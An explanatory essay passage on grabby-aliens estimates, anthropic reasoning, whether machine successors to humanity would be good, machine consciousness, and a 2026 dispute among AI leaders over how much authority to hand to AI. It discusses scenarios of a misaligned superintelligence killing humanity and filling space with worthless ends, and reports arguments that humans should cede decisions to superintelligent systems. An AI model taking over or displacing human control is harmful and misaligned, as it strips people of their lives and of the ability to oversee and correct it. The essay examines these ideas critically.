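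This solution doesn't work in the grabby model. At the low end of Hanson and colleagues' estimates, a grabby civilization eventually holds as many stars as 100 Milky Ways, which would support 10²¹ people on Olum's figures. Suppose it lasts a billion years, and each quiet civilization has 10 billion people and lasts a million years. For the quiet civilizations to have as many years of experience in total, there would have to be 100 trillion of them for each grabby one (*R* = 100 trillion), or about four for every star in its territory. Grabby civilizations would then have to be so rare that most of space never belonged to one, so they couldn't set a deadline.

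### What self-indication does to *R*

Under self-indication, our position needs no special explanation. Predicting a vast population of machines doesn't count against a theory, because the machines don't reduce the number of observers at our stage. But self-indication also favours large values of *R*, which is bad news for humanity.

Olson and Ord work this out for *q*, the share of civilizations at our stage that go on to expand, which is roughly 1/*R*. A smaller *q* allows more civilizations like ours, so they divide the starting probability of each value of *q* by that value.

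Suppose you think *R* is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000. Humanity's chance of becoming grabby is then about 5%. After the adjustment, *R* is 99% likely to be 1,000, and humanity's chance falls to 0.2%.

The cause can't be entirely harmless, such as a preference for staying at home. Olson and Ord split *q* into separate hurdles, such as surviving until the technology exists and then choosing to use it. The same adjustment applies to each hurdle, so we should become more pessimistic about survival too. Searching the sky doesn't change the estimate of *q*, whether or not it finds anyone. Successfully starting to expand would change the estimate, because the probability of that success is *q*, and multiplying by *q* cancels the adjustment exactly. The better estimate would then come too late to guide humanity.

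They also propose a test. Self-indication favours slow expansion as well as rare expansion, so spacecraft should run into unexpected speed limits. If very fast travel proved practical, that would discredit both this prediction and the pessimism about survival. But the test works only if expanders are hard to see. If astronomers would have seen any that were there, the empty sky cancels the preference for slow expansion, and fast ships would not be surprising.

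Cook finds the same shift towards large *R*. Of the possible worlds he sampled, the one that fits best under both rules has about 7,000 grabby civilizations in a volume the size of the observable universe, and an *R* of about 40. That value of *R* is partly a result of his starting assumptions, which cap it at 100.

Self-indication no longer counts against expansion if expanding civilizations simulate people like us, because worlds with more expanders then contain more people who seem to be in our position. Its pessimistic implication for our survival therefore depends on whether distant civilizations run such simulations.

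### What the rules do to the number of aliens

The two rules also give very different estimates of how many expanding civilizations exist. Under self-indication, Olson calculates that we would see an average of 1/*v*³ − 1 of them with perfect telescopes, where *v* is their expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The table compares this with his earlier estimates, which used self-sampling and assumed that humanity appeared at the average date.

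| Speed (share of the speed of light) | Visible, under self-sampling | Visible, under self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35 | 999 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.013 | 0.37 |

Self-indication gives about 29 times as many expanders as self-sampling at every expansion speed. On average, it implies that expanders already hold about half of the universe, compared with about 3% under self-sampling. The two estimates would be closer if humanity were a latecomer.

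Cook's results differ even more. With his middle set of assumptions, he calculates a probability of less than 0.1% that we are alone in the observable universe under self-indication. Under self-sampling, the probability is 85% if the reference class contains only observers in civilizations at our stage, and 89% if it also includes members of grabby civilizations.

Adding members of grabby civilizations to the class made much less difference than Barta's paradox might lead us to expect. It changed little because Cook's calculation already explains our early date without those civilizations.

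### An example from October 2026

*Where is everybody?* (October 2026) is an analysis of the Fermi paradox that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, commissioned from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude simulated 2 million universes, choosing unknowns such as the number of habitable planets at random, and gave more weight to those that fitted the evidence. The evidence included the timing of life on Earth and the lack of radio signals, alien visitors or galaxies that look settled.

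The main version draws no conclusion from the fact that we exist. It gives a 73% chance that we are alone, meaning that no other civilization has ever arisen in the Milky Way and none is on its way here from another galaxy. Changing only the rule gives different results:

| Rule | We are alone | Others arose here but never spread | Someone has spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conclusion from our existence | 73% | 16% | 11% |
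| Self-sampling from everyone in every civilization | 54% | 45% | about 1% |

Self-sampling probably has this effect because Claude's model allows for a barrier that stops all civilizations from spreading. In universes with such a barrier, no civilization has an enormous population, so people like us are typical. Without the barrier, expanding civilizations in other galaxies could contain most observers even if we were alone in the Milky Way.

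Under self-indication, the chance that we are alone falls below 1%. No other single assumption changed this estimate as much. Claude repeated the analysis 400 times with randomly varied assumptions. The typical result was 56%, and nine in ten results fell between 26% and 78%.

The 73% comes mostly from the starting assumptions. Claude gave a 47% chance that we are alone before considering any evidence. The evidence firmly ruled out only one explanation, that somebody has visibly settled the Milky Way, and ruling it out raised the figure by 26 points. Switching to the self-indication assumption lowers the figure by more than 70 points.

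## Whether a machine succession would be a good outcome

Predicting that machines will take over is different from thinking they should. Dick and Moravec argue that machines will take over because societies that build more intelligent machines tend to outcompete those that don't. But competition favours whatever spreads, even when it is harmful, as when cancer cells outcompete healthy ones.

The forecast can also become an excuse for building the machines. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* (Wright, 2026) notes that AI companies often defend their work by saying an adversary will build superintelligence if they don't. This assumes that somebody is bound to build it. Even if that is true, people still have some influence over which machines come first, how soon they arrive, and what happens to everyone alive at the time.

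### Machines as heirs

Moravec welcomed the prospect, writing in 1987 that the machines would deserve our pride "when they refer to themselves as our descendants". Musk has moved somewhat towards this view. In 2014 he hoped that humans were not just a boot loader for machine intelligence. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October he suggested that spreading superintelligence beyond Earth could be a form of success for humanity, though he still had concerns about AI safety.

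Two months later Musk was more protective of humans. In Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of an interview with Tablet magazine, he repeats that humans may be the boot loader for machine intelligence, but he sides with humans. He expects machine intelligence to exceed biological intelligence millions of times over, and would like it to act as humanity's guardian. He also recalls falling out with Larry Page, a founder of Google, who had called him a "speciesist" for worrying about what AI might do to people.

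The case for machine heirs starts from the idea that a good life consists of things like understanding, pleasure, friendship and achievement, none of which obviously requires a biological body. If machines can have these things, they could have more of them, for longer and in places where no animal could live. We already accept that our successors will differ from us. A farmer from the year 1000 would find much of modern life baffling or wicked, but few people think the farmer's way of life should have continued forever. On this view, it is speciesist to prefer a mediocre human future to a wonderful machine one only because the first is human.

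That reasoning has two gaps. It shows that a machine succession could be good, but not that it would be good with the machines we are likely to build. Children resemble their parents because of genes and upbringing, whereas a machine gets only what its makers manage to put into it. The reasoning also compares only the final outcomes, not how we reach them. A better successor would not give anyone the right to kill the people alive now, any more than a couple could justify killing one child by having a happier one.

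### What the machines want

The AI researcher Nate Soares accepts nearly all of the case for machine heirs. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* (Soares, 2022), he writes that machines can be people, that the best future would probably look alien to us, and that giving up superintelligence for good would be a terrible mistake. But he expects current methods to produce a superintelligence that wants something worthless and turns everything it can reach into it. He sorts possible futures into seven kinds:

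| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | The future achieves at least 95% of its potential value |
| Weak Utopia | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling all the space we could reach with splendid civilizations of ordinary humans |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as filling that space with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | No worse than empty space, with a lot of conscious experience |
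| Unconscious Meh | No worse than empty space, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than empty space |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows |

Soares then ranks four possible futures. He expects the best one if people build superintelligence and succeed in aiming it at what they would ideally want. A future in which humans somehow never built it would be much worse. A future in which an alien species that had solved the same problem took over our part of the universe might be much worse still, though he is less sure of that. The worst future would be one shaped by a superintelligence that humans had built but failed to aim properly, usually called *misaligned* AI.

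Soares roughly estimates that humans who never build superintelligence have a 50% chance of eventually being overpowered by evolved aliens, a 30% chance of being overpowered by a misaligned AI that aliens built, and a 20% chance of keeping control. According to a reply to *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* on the forum LessWrong, he gives humans who are left alone about an 82% chance of reaching at least Weak Utopia. Multiplying that by the 20% chance of keeping control gives about 16%, so on his figures a permanent ban on superintelligence would be unlikely to lead to a good future in human hands. He describes his numbers as unstable guesses.

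One reader objected that if Hanson is right that we will meet aliens in hundreds of millions of years, humans would have plenty of time to prepare. They could get smarter by slow biological means and reach the limits of technology long before then. The reply was that humans would still lose, because a mind the size of a planet could individually direct vast numbers of tiny machines while human pilots tried to follow a few. That seems right if the aliens are hostile and fight with full force, but it does little to establish whether they would want to fight.

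The disagreement between Soares and those who welcome machine heirs depends mostly on how much value would survive a mistake in the machines' goals. Soares defines misaligned AI as a superintelligence that isn't aligned with what we would ideally want, and one commenter on his essay took this to include near misses. If good futures are easy to reach, most near misses would still be full of interesting minds living well, and Moravec's pride would be justified. If value depends on getting many details right, a near miss could be worth almost nothing. Nobody has seen a superintelligence pursue its goals, so the evidence comes from much weaker systems and can't settle the matter.

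Making machines do what their owners want might not be enough for a good outcome. Another reader cut their estimate of the chance of a good outcome by about half, because many owners of obedient machines could still compete until everyone was worse off.

### Whether machine minds would feel anything

An AI could share our goals and still have no inner life. The philosopher Susan Schneider raised this possibility for aliens in *Alien minds* (Schneider, 2015) and developed it in *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2020). Her main argument is that consciousness in humans seems to go with tasks that are new or need slow, deliberate attention. Learning to drive takes concentration, for example, but an experienced driver on a familiar road hardly notices what their hands are doing. A superintelligence that had mastered everything might therefore not need consciousness. She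 also points out that nobody knows whether silicon can support it.

The comparison with driving is weaker than it looks, because an experienced driver is still conscious while thinking about something else. An advanced machine would also still meet new things, such as unsolved problems in science or rivals as clever as itself. Schneider's point about silicon is harder to answer, because there is no accepted theory of which physical systems are conscious.

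The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is more confident about aliens. In *A Reason to Be More Skeptical of Robot Consciousness Than Alien Consciousness*, he wrote that if aliens arrived in spaceships and seemed to cooperate, talk, plan and protect themselves, he would almost certainly think them conscious, even if he knew almost nothing about how their minds worked. He treats robots differently, explaining in *AI Mimics and AI Children* that we hesitate to call them conscious because we made them in our image. When engineers design a machine to look and sound like us, the design explains the resemblance, so the resemblance is little evidence of what is going on inside.

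The machines Dick has in mind fall between these two cases. They would not have copied humans, but their makers might have built them to imitate the makers themselves. If the machines then redesigned themselves for a million years, little of that imitation might remain, and complex behaviour would again be better evidence of a mind. Machines that succeed humans on Earth would be harder to judge. Their makers would have trained them on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about feelings, so anything they told us about their own experience would be weak evidence in either direction.

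Behaviour may not be enough to show consciousness, even in creatures that evolved. In an example from the discussion of Soares's essay, people always silently say "I sneezed" to themselves after sneezing, and this remark matters morally. Dogs sneeze for the same reasons, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they also make the remark, because the sneeze is fully explained without it. Similarly, evolution might produce planning and language in many species and consciousness in only a few of them. But nobody knows whether consciousness is an optional extra, like the silent remark, or part of what makes planning and language possible.

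For someone who thinks that only experience has value, a 50% chance that the machines feel nothing would halve the expected value of a machine future, even if their goals were perfectly chosen. Soares's category Unconscious Meh can include a universe full of activity but without experience. Other people may care about more than experience. One suggestion in the same discussion is that humans might, on reflection, much prefer a universe of unconscious evolved creatures going about their lives to an empty one.

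Another suggestion is that civilizations could make a trade over consciousness. If aliens don't care whether their minds are conscious and we don't care about the exact shape of our computer chips, they could agree to build conscious minds and we could agree to use the shape they like. Each side would get something it values while giving up very little. But each would have to be able to check what the other had built, and nobody yet knows how to check for consciousness.

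### What is lost if Earth stays quiet

In the grabby aliens model, if Earth's descendants never expanded, neighbouring civilizations would eventually take nearly all the space that our descendants would have held. The loss would be the difference between how well our descendants would have used that space and how well those civilizations would use it.

Hanson and colleagues' estimates imply that our descendants' share would be between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If no one else is out there, the limit is how far ships can travel before the expansion of the universe carries other galaxies out of reach. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that ships travelling at half the speed of light could reach 116 million galaxies. The table gives the loss from staying at home as the number of galaxies our own descendants would otherwise run.

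| Worth of a neighbour's galaxy, compared with ours | Neighbours, small share | Neighbours, large share | We are alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 | 30 million | 116 million |
| Half | 50,000 | 15 million | 116 million |
| Nine-tenths | 10,000 | 3 million | 116 million |
| The same | 0 | 0 | 116 million |

The last column doesn't vary because there are no neighbours to use the space. Its figure is probably too low compared with the others, since Hanson and colleagues count very small galaxies and Armstrong and Sandberg appear to count mainly large ones. At 99% of the speed of light, the 116 million galaxies become 4.1 billion.

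Soares's guesses suggest a rough value for alien territory. He thinks that about a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI, though he admits to having little argument for the figure. If the territory of those AIs is worth nothing to us, and the territory of the other two-thirds of species is worth three-quarters as much as ours, then alien territory is worth half as much as ours on average. He also writes that even if there are friendly aliens, the fate of everything within roughly 250 million light-years depends on what humans build. That distance fits the grabby model fairly well. At half the speed of light, and ignoring the expansion of the universe, our descendants would have spread between 100 million and a billion light-years by the time they met anyone.

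Even a small chance that we are alone matters, because the stakes are much larger in that case. Suppose there is a 10% chance that we are alone and a 90% chance that we have neighbours whose galaxies are worth half as much as ours. The expected loss from staying at home is then 11.6 million galaxies from the first possibility and, with the large share, 13.5 million from the second. With the small share, the second adds only 45,000. If we are probably alone, as Cook estimates, the first possibility would account for most of the loss in every case, but the self-indication assumption would almost rule it out.

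In the model, neighbouring civilizations also affect how bad a failed succession would be. If an AI wiped out humanity and then stayed on Earth, the neighbours would still get the space. If it filled 30 million galaxies with something worthless, it would also prevent the neighbours from creating 15 million galaxies' worth of value there. With no neighbours, a worthless expansion would be no worse for the rest of the universe than no expansion. Other civilizations therefore make it less urgent for our descendants to spread and more important to keep a machine with bad goals from spreading.

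Soares thinks it would probably be good for humans to meet aliens one day, even though we would then have less space. A reader replied that a civilization alone in the universe could have the same experience by letting new species evolve and giving them a share of the galaxies. It could also choose how much to give them. If that is right, being alone is better for a civilization that uses its freedom well.

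None of this is a reason to hurry. If the nearest neighbour is 200 million years from meeting us, a 500-year delay would move the eventual border 250 years' travel closer to us. Our descendants would lose about four-millionths of their territory, and even a million-year delay would lose them less than 1%. The greater danger is a disaster during the delay. If the risk were 1% each century, humanity would have about a 5% chance of dying out within the 500 years. The delay would then be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a good succession by more than about a twentieth, for example from 50% to 53%. The delay would also be bad for people alive now whom a superintelligence might have cured.

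All of these sums depend on the assumption that it is good for more people, or more minds, to exist and live well. Someone who cares only about people who already exist, or will exist anyway, would see no loss if our descendants never reached other galaxies. They would still have strong reason to object to an AI that killed them.

### The dispute of November 2026

By late 2026, leaders of AI companies were arguing publicly about a more immediate version of the question: how much people should let AI decide. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reasoned that once an AI prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any person, more people will die if it isn't allowed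 to decide. They compared this to driving, which they think people should mostly give up once driverless cars are clearly safer.

Executives at other companies objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be comfortable with a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Mills also listed past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that society would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI, and in 2024 he said that AI systems might one day lead research projects and give orders to humans. He had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

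Amodei responded the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He accused Axios of confusing an AI that governs with one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and rival executives of using slogans about human control without changing what they build. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with him. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier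 remarks.

Those remarks are mostly about tasks, so they are compatible with his denial, though AI systems that led research and gave people orders would be close to the line he draws. The line is sensible. People can measure whether a car is safe because they agree that fewer crashes are better, but governing is largely deciding what counts as better, so no safety record could show that a machine should take it over.

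This distinction may be hard to maintain, however, because many separate tasks can add up to something like government. People could put machines in charge of banking, medicine, weapons and scientific research without ever voting to do so, each for a good reason of its own, until they could no longer follow what the systems were doing. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears this kind of loss more than killer robots. People could recover from such a mistake if they kept the ability to take decisions back, but that ability would be hard to use once they had stopped understanding the decisions.
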